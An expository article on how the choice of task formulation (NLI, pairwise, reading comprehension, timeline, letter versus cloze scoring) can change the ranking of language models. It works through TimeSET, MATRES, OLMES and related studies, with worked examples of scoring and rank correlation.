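# Evaluating one language model under several task formulations: when a single formulation misranks models

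## What a task formulation is and how it can change a ranking

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers, and usually rank the models by their scores. Each task needs a formulation, which specifies what the model receives, what kind of answer it must return, and how the evaluator interprets that answer as a solution. For example, to test whether a model follows the order of events in a news story, an evaluator can ask it to judge a statement, answer a question or write out a timeline. Changing the formulation often changes the models' scores. It may also change their ranking, which matters more to anyone choosing between them.

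### One question in four forms

*Formulation Comparison for Timeline Construction using LLMs* (Hasegawa, Kandukuri and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-sentence example that illustrates the range of task formulations. The first sentence is "Yesterday, I went to a bookstore and bought a novel." In the second, the writer adds that they last visited the shop a month ago. The three events happened in the order visited, went, bought, although "visited" comes last in the text.

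In natural language inference (NLI), the model judges whether a statement is true given a text. The evaluator supplies the bookstore text and the statement that "bought" happened after "went". The model should answer yes, and the evaluator then records one order, "went" before "bought". The pairwise formulation names two events and asks for the relation between them, so the right answer for "went" and "bought" is the label BEFORE. In machine reading comprehension (MRC), the model answers a question about a text, here with a list. Asked what happened after "visited", it should return "went" and "bought". That answer gives two orders but not the order of "went" and "bought" themselves, because Hasegawa and colleagues attach no meaning to the sequence of the list. Structured output asks for the whole answer as one organised object, here a timeline with one event in each of three slots, which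 gives all three pairwise orders.

The formulations also divide the task into different numbers of questions. Hasegawa and colleagues allow three relations (before, after, and around the same time) and test every combination. For the three bookstore events, this makes 18 NLI statements, 6 pairwise questions and 9 MRC questions, but only one request for a timeline. The effect of a single error therefore depends on the formulation. When several answers concern the same pair of events, they take a majority vote, so one wrong answer may not change the result. The single timeline answer has no such check. A model that copies the order of the text will write "went, bought, visited", which misplaces one event and gets two of the three pairs wrong.

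### Wording, syntax and scoring

Evaluators often change other things along with the formulation, then attribute the whole effect to the formulation. One of these is prompt wording, the phrasing within one formulation. For example, "Is this true?" and "Does the text support this?" are two wordings of the same NLI question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets a strict test for wording variants: they must keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring fixed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four such variants. The range is not always this small, since Messing also cites work in which formatting choices alone produced a spread of 76 points.

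Output syntax is the notation of the answer. The same bookstore timeline can be written as three numbered lines, as Python code or as JSON, a notation of named fields that other software can read. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave the same models identical prompts, such as a request to name a tree, and changed only the notation of the reply. This shifted 53% of the models' stable default answers. These prompts have no correct answer, so the result does not measure accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring a structured notation lowered accuracy for most combinations of task, format and open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), while recent closed models lost almost none. An evaluator who compares a plain yes/no test with a timeline in JSON changes both the kind of answer and its notation, and the change in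 notation may hurt some models more than others.

The scoring rule, which turns answers into a number, is separate from the formulation. The formulation includes how an answer is read, such as taking BEFORE to mean "went, then bought", while the scoring rule sets how much credit a partly correct timeline gets. The scoring rule can reverse a ranking by itself. For example, one model might order three events perfectly in half its timelines and exactly backwards in the other half, while a second model swaps two neighbouring events every time. The first model wins by 50% to 0% if only a perfect timeline gets credit, but the second wins by 67% to 50% if every correctly ordered pair gets credit.

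### Chance level

A score of 60% means different things on a two-way and a four-way question. Blind guessing earns 50% on average with two options and 25% with four, and this average is the chance level. To put such scores on one scale, evaluators subtract the chance level *c* from the accuracy *a* and divide by the room left above chance:

adjusted score = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

*MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts whose questions vary in their number of options, uses this adjustment. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect model scores 1. The 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four. The formula can be derived by assuming that a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, and solving for *p* gives the adjusted score. Real models can also rule out some options and guess among the rest, so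 *p* may not equal the share of answers they know.

The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. A random ordering of three events is completely right one time in six, but it gets each pair right half the time. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on industrial machinery, sets a chance level for each of its five answer formats. A score of 0.5 is at chance on its multi-select items, where the model marks each option true or false, but above chance on an item with one right option in four. A model can also score points without skill by always giving the same answer. Only 6 of the 18 NLI statements about the bookstore are true, so a model that always answers no gets 67% of them right.

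The adjustment cannot change the order of the models within one formulation that has a fixed number of options, because it rescales every score in the same way. It can change the order when an evaluator averages over formulations. Suppose model A scores 70% on two-way questions and 50% on four-way questions, while model B scores 60% and 62%. Model B has the higher raw average, 61% to 60%, but model A has the higher adjusted average, 0.37 to 0.35.

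### When the order holds and when it reverses

A simple additive model separates the ways in which a formulation can matter:

score = overall mean + model effect + formulation effect + interaction + error

The model effect is how far a model stands above or below the average across formulations, and the formulation effect is how much easier or harder a formulation is for models in general. The model-by-formulation interaction is how much better or worse a model does on a particular formulation than those two effects would predict. Error is whatever would change with another run or another sample of questions. Messing fits a larger statistical model of this kind, with terms for test items, wordings and their interactions with the language models, and advises evaluators to treat output format as a separate factor because a new format can alter what the test measures. NIST's *Expanding the AI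 Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* argues for stating such a model explicitly, since evaluators who report only an average still rely on assumptions but leave them unstated.

If we use the equation to subtract one model's score from another's under the same formulation, the overall mean and the formulation effect cancel because they are the same for both models. The remaining gap consists of the difference in model effects, the difference in interactions, and error. A formulation's general difficulty therefore cannot by itself change which of the two models ranks higher.

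Take two invented models, scored in percent, with error left out. In this table the timeline is harder for both:

| | NLI | Timeline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 60 |

The overall mean is 65, the model effects are +5 and −5, and the formulation effects are +10 and −10. These add up to the score in every cell, so the interaction is zero. Both models score 20 points lower on the timeline, and A stays 10 points ahead.

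Now let the interaction come in:

| | NLI | Timeline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 54 | 67 |
| Model B | 66 | 60 | 63 |

The overall mean is again 65. The model effects have shrunk to +2 and −2 and the formulation effects to +8 and −8. These effects alone would put A at 75 on NLI and 59 on the timeline. A actually scores 5 points higher than that on NLI and 5 points lower on the timeline, while B scores 5 points lower than its effects predict on NLI and 5 points higher on the timeline. A's general advantage is 4 points, but on the timeline the interaction favors B by 10, so B leads by 6. If the interaction were 1 point in each cell instead of 5, A would still lead on the timeline by 2 points.

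The average drop from NLI to timeline is 16 points in the table where the order reverses and 20 in the table where it holds, so a large change in scores is no evidence of a change in ranking. The evaluator has to check whether the models' scores changed by different amounts, and whether that difference exceeds the gap between the models. Adjusting for chance cannot undo such a reversal, because A still leads on one formulation and B on the other. With only one score in each cell, however, interaction cannot be distinguished from error, so a reversal may be luck.

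Current models do show interactions between model and formulation. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when AI agents act and when they ask first, put the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. Each model's largest shift in how often it chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the format with the greatest influence differed from model to model. If there were no interaction, changing the format would have shifted all the models alike. However, the benchmark measures disposition, and a model that acts more often is not necessarily more capable.

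*ClinEdge* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill. It tested seven models on six clinical cases, each once as multiple choice and once with a free response, and 16 of the 42 verdicts flipped between pass and fail. Ten flips favoured the free response and six the multiple choice, so total passes rose only from 8 with multiple choice to 12 with free response. Many of the flips reflect the clinical case rather than an interaction between model and formulation. On one case about the cervical spine, one model passed the multiple-choice version and all seven passed the free response. The other six all flipped from fail to pass, which is an effect of format on that case and barely changes the ranking.

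### Measuring how far two rankings agree

With more than two models, evaluators summarise the agreement between two orderings by a rank correlation, a number from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for the same order. Suppose five models finish as follows:

| Model | Rank under NLI | Rank under timeline | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
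| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, of which eight keep their order and two reverse it, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho uses the squared differences in rank, which add up to 4 here. For *n* models, rho is 1 minus six times that sum divided by *n*(*n*² − 1), or 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rho penalises one long fall more than several small ones, and the two coefficients are not interchangeable. Neither gives special weight to first place. Tau would be 0.8 if only A and B had swapped, making B the winner, and also if only D and E had swapped, leaving A first.

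Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, used rho to measure how closely multiple-choice versions of benchmarks, which take less compute, reproduce the model rankings of the free-text originals. Rho was 0.90 for mathematical word problems and 0.70 for code. In mathematics, multiple-choice scores rose early in training and then flattened, while free-text scores followed quite a different curve, but both versions ranked the models in nearly the same order.

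In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change. They ranked six small Norwegian models under two evaluation setups and obtained a tau of −0.6 between the rankings. With no ties, that means 12 of the 15 pairs reversed. The setups differed in formulation, since one scored full answer texts and the other had the models pick a letter. But they also differed in how they rescaled scores, averaged over tasks, corrected for answer length and awarded credit, so the comparison shows the combined effect of all these choices and cannot isolate the effect of the formulation.

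### Elicitation and the choice of a fair comparison

If A wins on NLI and B on the timeline, an evaluator still has to decide what to report about the two models. That decision depends largely on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including better prompts, outside tools, picking the best of several attempts, and having copies of a model criticise each other. Choosing a formulation that suits the model can also help elicit its abilities. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim which leaves out how the testers elicited the performance is a claim about a test configuration. On that view, the timeline column alone does not support the conclusion that B is better at ordering events.

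*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members. It ties the right level of elicitation to what the evaluator wants to measure, which may be typical performance in use rather than a model's ceiling. It recommends the same scoring criteria for every model, but how far prompts and settings should also match depends on the goal. Evaluators can therefore still disagree about formulations, and there are four main positions. One is to test every model under several formulations, so that no single one decides the ranking. Another is to give each model the format in which it does best, on the grounds that a poor format hides ability. A third is to put comparability first and fix one formulation for all models, accepting that it suits some better than others. The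 fourth is to train every model on the format before the test, so that unequal practice with it no longer affects the comparison.

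## The case for testing each model under several formulations

An evaluator can test how well models order events in several reasonable ways, and none is inherently the correct one. If the choice of formulation changes which model ranks highest, a ranking under one formulation depends partly on an arbitrary decision, and the evaluator ought to check it under others. To find out whether the choice has this effect, researchers have to change the formulation while keeping the texts and correct answers fixed. Hasegawa and colleagues did this in 2024 with a new dataset, TimeSET.

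### One set of timelines, four ways of asking

TimeSET consists of 50 English articles from Wikinews, a volunteer news site, on 27 topics, from shipwrecks to elections. Expert annotators marked the salient events in each article, about seven on average. An event counts as salient if it could appear in a short summary and is relevant to the article's title. The annotators then linked the events by starting time, using one kind of link for "after" and another for events that happened around the same time and whose order the text doesn't specify. Ten articles were used to develop the guidelines, leaving 40 for testing. On three articles that both experts annotated, they agreed fairly well about which events were salient (0.74, where 1 is full agreement) and closely about the order of the events both had marked (0.90). The models receive the article and the marked events, so they only have to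 find the order.

From this one set of right orders the researchers generated all four formulations from the bookstore example. For *n* events and *k* relations (three here), NLI needs a statement for every ordered pair of events and every relation, the pairwise version a question for every ordered pair, and MRC a question for every event and relation. The number of prompts therefore grows at very different rates:

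| Formulation | Prompts per article | With 7 events | With 14 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | *n*(*n* − 1)*k* | 126 | 546 |
| Pairwise | *n*(*n* − 1) | 42 | 182 |
| MRC | *nk* | 21 | 42 |
| Timeline | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### From answers to a score

Hasegawa and colleagues compared the four versions by the order each gives for pairs of events. A majority vote decides the order, with ties broken at random. For each pair, the vote uses six NLI statements (two sequences times three relations) or six MRC questions (three about each event), but only two pairwise questions. Any contradiction between the two pairwise answers is therefore a tie. If a model gives one order when asked about "went" and "bought" and the opposite order when asked about "bought" and "went", the order is chosen at random.

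The evaluation program turns a timeline into a graph with arrows from earlier events to later ones, and it counts one event as before another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. For seven events in seven slots, six arrows are enough to fix the order of all 21 pairs. A timeline also cannot contain a contradiction, whereas in the other three formulations a model can put A before B, B before C, and C before A. The researchers left such cycles in place to measure what the models do without help.

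The score is F1, computed for each article and then averaged over articles. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's orders that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right orders that the model found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose an article has 20 correct orders and a model returns 10, of which 8 are right. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4, and F1 is 0.53.

Differences in prompt wording could easily have hidden the effect of the formulation, so the researchers wrote ten templates for each formulation. They ran each template with zero, one or two demonstrations, which are worked examples placed before the question. Each demonstration includes a whole article, so more than two would have exceeded the models' input limit. This gives up to thirty setups for each combination of model and formulation, and the reported figure is their median.

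### Flan-T5 and T5 change places

The main comparison covers five open models. Three are 7-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama 2 family: the base model, a chat version, and CodeLlama, which is specialised for code. The other two are Google's T5 and Flan-T5, with 3 billion parameters each. Flan-T5 is T5 after instruction tuning, which is further training on a large set of tasks written as instructions.

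No formulation was best for every model. Flan-T5 did strikingly well with NLI, but MRC and the timeline had better average results across the models. Within the Llama 2 family, the best scores were similar across formulations, though CodeLlama did relatively better on the more structured ones. An evaluator who picked the formulation with the best average would therefore miss the strongest pairing of model and formulation.

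The order of T5 and Flan-T5 matters more for the argument. Flan-T5 beat T5 on NLI and pairwise questions but lost to it on MRC and the timeline. The two models have the same size and design, and differ only in instruction tuning. An evaluator who used only NLI would conclude that the tuning had improved the model's grasp of event order, while one who used only timelines would conclude that it had damaged it. In terms of the additive model, the interaction was larger than the general difference between the two models.

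Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from task familiarity, since Flan-T5's tuning data included various NLI datasets. But the data also included a diverse set of reading-comprehension tasks, and Flan-T5 still lost on MRC. They conclude that familiarity may not be the main reason and leave the question open.

### Why separate datasets cannot settle the matter

Researchers had built event-ordering datasets in several formulations before TimeSET, and one might hope to compare formulations by comparing scores across them. Hasegawa and colleagues ran such a benchmark too. It gave these results for three sizes of Llama 2, prompted without further training:

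| Dataset | Formulation and score | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TemporalNLI | NLI, accuracy | 0.269 | 0.336 | 0.329 |
| MATRES | Pairwise, F1 | 0.139 | 0.457 | 0.290 |
| TDDiscourse | Pairwise, F1 | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.033 |
| TORQUE | MRC, exact match | 0.118 | 0.086 | 0.158 |

The 13B and 70B models are almost level on TemporalNLI, but the 13B model is far ahead on MATRES and the 70B model is ahead on TORQUE. This looks like a reversal between the pairwise and MRC formulations, but the datasets also differ in several other ways. MATRES covers events in the same or neighbouring sentences. TORQUE includes questions about what *may* have happened, and its exact-match rule gives no credit for a nearly complete list.

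Differences between datasets other than formulation can also reverse the ranking of two models. MATRES and TDDiscourse are both pairwise, yet the 70B model leads the 7B model by 0.151 on MATRES and trails it by 0.114 on TDDiscourse, where the events lie more than one sentence apart. A reversal between MATRES and TORQUE therefore cannot be attributed to formulation. TimeSET is useful because it removes the differences in text and annotation.

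### How much weight the reversal can bear

TimeSET's formulations still differ in the number of answers per article, and three of them benefit from voting while the timeline does not. A later experiment in *Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) indicates how much such processing can affect scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the relations between events in a document in two ways. It either took one pair at a time, going through the relations until it answered yes, or labeled all pairs in a single reply. On OmniTemp, the paper's set of news summaries with 15 to 18 events each, GPT-4o scored 67.2 pair by pair and 62.3 in a single reply.

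They then improved the single-reply method. Having the model first write a timeline in ordinary prose raised the score to 68.5, a majority vote over five runs raised it to 72.4, and an algorithm that removes contradictions raised it to 74.5. These additions moved the method from 5 points behind to 7 points ahead, so which formulation scored higher depended on the steps added before and after the model's answer. Since Eirew and colleagues used only GPT-4o for this comparison, it cannot show a change in the ranking of models.

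In TimeSET, the kind of answer a formulation asks for explains the reversal better than the number of votes on each pair of events. Flan-T5 won on the formulations that ask for a short verdict on two events and lost on those that ask for a list of events. NLI and MRC both give a model six chances to judge each pair, yet Flan-T5 won on NLI and lost on MRC.

A more serious doubt about the reversal is that T5 often could not produce a usable answer. In the benchmark on existing datasets, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored exactly zero on all four. Random answers to TemporalNLI's two-way questions would sometimes be right, so T5 probably gave no answer that the scoring program could read. T5's lead on the MRC formulation of TimeSET also did not recur on TORQUE, the only other MRC dataset in the study, where Flan-T5 scored 0.028 and T5 scored zero. Exact match is a harsh rule, though, and both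 scores are very low.

The sample is also narrow. It has only forty articles, and the researchers excluded those with many parallel events and those whose text order almost matches the order of events, such as obituaries. The spread they report across templates and demonstrations shows how much the prompt matters, but not how the medians would change with forty other articles. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and are very small by current standards. TimeSET shows that a reversal on identical material is possible, but learning whether such reversals are common requires other experiments.

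### An earlier test with exam questions

Researchers had recast datasets in other formulations before TimeSET. In *Reading Comprehension as Natural Language Inference*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) used RACE, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese school students with four options per question. They excluded the fill-in-the-blank items, about 44% of the dataset, because those already amount to statements. In the question-answering version, the model read a passage followed by a question and one option. In the NLI version, grammatical rules first combined the question and the option into a single statement. They then trained one copy of RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it, on each version.

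Overall, the NLI copy answered 82.09% of the test questions correctly and the question-answering copy 79.84%. Both versions use one input per option and neither needs a vote, so this comparison avoids the main imbalance in TimeSET. The NLI copy did better on deduction (88.29% to 81.91%) but worse on questions with a negation, such as which statement is *not* true (77.77% to 80.86%).

Recasting questions as statements introduced errors. A question about the best title for a passage, with the option "Blame! Blame!", became the statement "The best title of the passage's blame." When Mishra and colleagues examined the 328 development questions on which the two copies disagreed, they found that the conversion rules had garbled about half. Among the 175 sound conversions, NLI was right 109 times and question answering 66 times, so bad conversions do not explain NLI's advantage. The study tested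 only one kind of model, so it cannot show whether the formulation changes a ranking. But it does show that evaluators must check whether recasting preserved the content, since failure on a garbled statement is not evidence of poor reading. TimeSET largely avoids this problem because its templates insert marked events into fixed sentences.

### Seven models on the same event pairs

Much stronger evidence of changes in ranking comes from Roccabruna, Rizzoli and Riccardi (2024), in *Will LLMs Replace the Encoder-Only Models in Temporal Relation Classification?*, who crossed seven models with three formulations on each of three news datasets. The model saw the sentences that contain two marked events and had to determine how the events relate in time. In the first formulation it wrote the label, such as "before". In the second it answered one yes/no question for each relation, each in a separate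 prompt. In the third it answered the same questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in view. The score was F1 on the same event pairs throughout, averaged over five different sets of demonstrations. On MATRES, four of the models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Label | Separate questions | Questions in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.2 | 14.8 | 56.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.7 | 8.5 | 31.1 |
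| Llama 2 70B | 36.6 | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-3 | 54.0 | 8.0 | 55.6 |

Llama 2 13B leads the 7B model by 5.5 points when both write a label but trails it by 25.2 when both answer questions in sequence. GPT-3 leads Llama 2 70B by 17.4 points with labels but trails it by 9.7 with questions in sequence. Of the 21 pairs among the seven models, 11 change order between the two formulations. Kendall's tau is −0.05, so the ranking under one formulation is almost useless for predicting the other. The second dataset also has 11 pairs that change order, while the third, TB-Dense, has only 5.

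Part of the effect comes from inconsistent answers. When asked about each relation separately, the models said yes to more than one for about 12% of the event pairs on average, and Roccabruna and colleagues counted those replies as failures. Answering in sequence removed the contradictions. The models were also weak at the task under every formulation. A small RoBERTa-based classifier trained on MATRES scored 87.6, more than 20 points above the best prompted model. When models do a task this poorly, the form of the question can affect their results a lot. After the researchers trained the 7B and 13B models on the task, the 13B model scored higher under all three formulations on MATRES, but the ranking of the two still changed with the formulation on the second dataset.

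### Newer models and information extraction

If formulation matters mainly to weak models, its effect should shrink as models improve. A small comparison in *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) fits that expectation. It tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on named entity recognition (finding and labeling names of certain kinds) in biomedical text. The models answered by inserting tags, completing a Python function, or returning JSON. Across these formats, GPT-4o-mini's score ranged from 71.3 to 77.6 and GPT-4o's from 80.1 to 82.7. Format affected the weaker model more, which is an interaction, but GPT-4o scored higher in all three formats.

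Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, testing eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with five output formats. In one format, the model copies the sentence and puts brackets around the names. In another, it lists each name with the positions of its first and last characters. On two standard datasets, the average F1 was 91.9 with brackets and 53.9 with character positions. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) give a likely reason for such failures in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*. Language models process text in chunks that usually span several characters, so they can't directly access a character's position and have to guess it.

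Despite this drop of 38 points, Zhan and colleagues' ranking changed little. Only 4 of the 28 pairs of models change order between the two formats, for a tau of 0.71. The largest change is at the top, where LLaMA3.1-8B leads Gemma2-9B by 0.3 points with brackets but trails by 5.2 with character positions. These are single runs, so the small lead could be due to chance. The results may differ from those on MATRES partly because Zhan and colleagues trained every model on every format before the test.

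Evaluators can also change the formulation unintentionally. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) compares three phrasings of a request to extract facts from hospital discharge notes. One describes the task in prose, one has the model quote its evidence first, and one is a questionnaire with a separate question for each field. The questionnaire replaces one large answer with many small ones, so it changes the formulation as well as the wording.

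Recent work on event ordering shows more clearly how well current models perform than how they would rank under other formulations. Li and Carenini (2025) found in *BeDiscovER* that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained 10 to 20% over earlier models on two event-ordering datasets. However, *BeDiscovER* uses a question-answering format for every task. *TIME* (2025) has separate tasks for comparing two events and for building a timeline, and small models scored below 10% on timelines in two of its datasets. But the two tasks pose different problems, so the low scores partly reflect harder questions.

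*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tests five recent models on the most demanding formulation so far. The model reads a story and fills in a table with one row and one column for every event, choosing among 13 relations for each pair. If a row has one symbol too many or too few, the scoring program cannot tell which symbol belongs to which event and discards the row. For stories with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite gave usable answers for at least 96.8% of the cells. For stories with more than 40 events, they gave usable answers for 33.6%, 9.9% and 31.0%, respectively.

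Three models filled in a small table about equally well, but on a large one GPT-6-Luna lost far more of its answers than the other two. Questions about single pairs might favour GPT-6-Luna on long stories, because they have no long rows to get wrong. This would be an interaction of the kind TimeSET suggested, but among current models and tied to the length of the answer. The experiment cannot confirm it, because Sakhawat and colleagues used one prompt and one output format. They list other formats among the things still to test.

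## The case for giving each model the format that suits it

A model that loses a table row because it wrote one extra symbol may still know the order of the events. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should test it in the format in which it does best. A score from a format that suits the model poorly reflects both its ability and its trouble with the format, so a ranking of such scores partly orders the models by that trouble. Multiple-choice tests are the clearest place to examine this view, because evaluators have two standard ways of getting an answer from a model and often use both.

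### Letter and cloze scoring

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, illustrates the two formats with a school science question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and the options, labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluation program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

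In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but not the options. The program adds each option to the prompt separately, computes the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. This is closer than a conventional multiple-choice exam to what a model learns in its first stage of training, which is to continue text. Gu and colleagues recount that the developers of GPT-3 introduced the cloze format in 2020 because it led to much better performance.

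Cloze scoring has to deal with the length of the options. A model processes text in chunks called tokens, and the probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long options tend to lose. Suppose a text describes a man putting bread in a toaster and breaks off at "Moments later, he". With invented probabilities, two possible endings might score as follows:

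| Ending | Token probabilities | Product | Logarithm | Logarithm per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes out the toasted bread. | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.0012 | −6.73 | −1.12 |
| starts driving. | 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.0020 | −6.21 | −2.07 |

The absurd ending wins under the plain product of token probabilities because it is short. Dividing the logarithm of that product by the number of tokens reverses the result, with the absurd ending scoring −2.07 and the other −1.12. Some evaluators divide by the number of characters instead. Another method corrects for phrases that are common everywhere by dividing the option's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone.

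No normalisation can fix the score of an option such as "none of the above" in the cloze format. That option is correct only if all the others are wrong, and a cloze prompt doesn't include the others. The probability the model assigns to the phrase depends on how often such questions end that way, and would be the same if the evaluator replaced a wrong option with the right one. Questions that begin "Which of the following" have a milder form of the same problem.

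### Keeping the better of two scores

The choice of format can hide a difference between models, as shown by published scores that Gu and colleagues collected for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A Hugging Face leaderboard used the cloze format and scored Llama2-13B at 59.4% and Llama3-8B at 60.2%. Meta's own evaluation for Llama 3 used the letter format, also with 25 demonstrations, and scored them at 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points instead of 0.8.

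Small models that have only learned to continue text often can't use the letter format at all, so OLMES runs each model in both formats and keeps the better score. Of the seven models in Gu and colleagues' comparison on ARC-Challenge, three have a letter score (67.3% to 79.3%) and four have a cloze score (45.3% to 54.2%). The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMES, also used the standard for its OLMo 2 models in 2025.

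The rule lets the format vary by model but fixes almost everything else, including the prompt wording and five hand-picked demonstrations. Gu and colleagues also considered letting the length normalisation vary by model. They compared four normalisation methods on 15 models and found that using one fixed method per benchmark lowered scores by about a point at most, compared with using the best method for each model.

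Keeping the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result somewhat. It also means comparing scores from different tasks. Both formats have the same chance level, but only a model that sees the options can rule some of them out. The 25-point gap between Llama3-8B's letter score and Llama2-7B's cloze score therefore includes any benefit Llama3-8B got from seeing the options.

### Twenty-two models in both formats

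Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested 22 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks in both formats. Without demonstrations, the average accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Letter (%) | Cloze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
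| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

The first five benchmarks consist of questions about science, general knowledge and common sense, and the models did better on them when answering by letter. The last three require a continuation. HellaSwag, for example, gives the start of a scene and four possible endings. Lee and colleagues attribute the cloze format's advantage on these three to the models' training, which also consists of continuing text.

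All 22 models did better with letters on ARC-Challenge, and 21 did better with cloze on HellaSwag. The rankings still depend on the format because the size of the advantage varied widely between models. On ARC-Challenge, the letter format's advantage ranged from 9 points for Llama-3.2-1B to 52 for Qwen3-14B-Base. As a result, Qwen3-8B-Base leads Mistral-7B-Instruct with letters (92.5% to 77.9%) but trails it with cloze (41.0% to 49.2%). Spearman's rho between the two rankings of the 22 models, calculated from Lee and colleagues' individual scores, is 0.65 on ARC-Challenge and only 0.29 on HellaSwag.

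Part of the disagreement on HellaSwag comes from models scoring at chance. Ten of the 22 models scored between 25% and 26% with letters, so their order in that format is practically random. The cause may be the prompt, which labels the scene "Context:", lists the four endings, and closes with "Completion:", but has no instruction to choose a letter. The OLMES prompt for the same benchmark includes an instruction to choose the best continuation.

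Demonstrations, which show the model what to do, helped most in the format that a benchmark did not favour. With one demonstration, Qwen3-8B-Base's letter score on HellaSwag rose from 29.2% to 84.5%. With ten, the average letter score on HellaSwag rose from 34.4% to 64.0%, while the average cloze score gained 1 point. On ARC-Challenge, the cloze score rose instead, from 41.5% to 54.5%.

On ARC-Challenge, ten demonstrations also made the two formats' rankings agree more closely. Rho rose to 0.95, although models still scored 25 points higher on average with the letter format. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in how well the models handled a prompt without demonstrations. On HellaSwag, rho rose only to 0.43. All six Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters now did better with letters, while 11 of the 12 Llama and Mistral models still did better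 with cloze.

For two of these models, even the best-format rule gives no stable winner on HellaSwag:

| Model | Letter, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Letter, ten examples | Cloze, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.1 | 70.8 | 82.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 78.5 | 53.8 | 78.8 |

If each model gets its better format, Llama leads by 8 points without examples and Qwen leads by 3 with ten examples. The benchmark has over 10,000 questions, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected. "The best format" means the best of the setups the evaluator tried, and trying more setups can change the winner.

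### A format for every question

Lee and colleagues go further and choose the format separately for each question. They ran a model on training questions in both formats. If only one format gave the right answer, they usually labelled the question with that format. If both did, they used the format in which the model was clearly more confident, and if neither did, they dropped the question. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label and used its predictions to pick the format for each test question.

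The average gain over the better single format was 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag. On the five question-answering benchmarks, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.7. Lee and colleagues conclude that testing with one fixed format may underestimate what models can do.

The large gains have a serious problem because, according to the paper's description, the classifier receives the index of the answer along with the question and options, which would reveal which option is correct. Suppose a model always picks A in the letter format. The classifier can then learn to choose the letter format whenever the right answer is A and cloze otherwise, so the model gets full marks on every question whose answer is A without understanding any of them.

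The reported scores are close to what such a leak would produce. On PIQA, which has two options per question, Llama-3.2-1B scored 49.1% with letters and 76.7% with cloze. If it always picked the same letter, the classifier could collect that 49.1% in full and leave the other 50.9% of the questions to cloze:

0.491 + 0.509 × 0.767 = 0.881

The reported score is 88.4%. The same calculation gives 90.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a reported 91.0%. On HellaSwag, it gives 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with a reported 71.8%.

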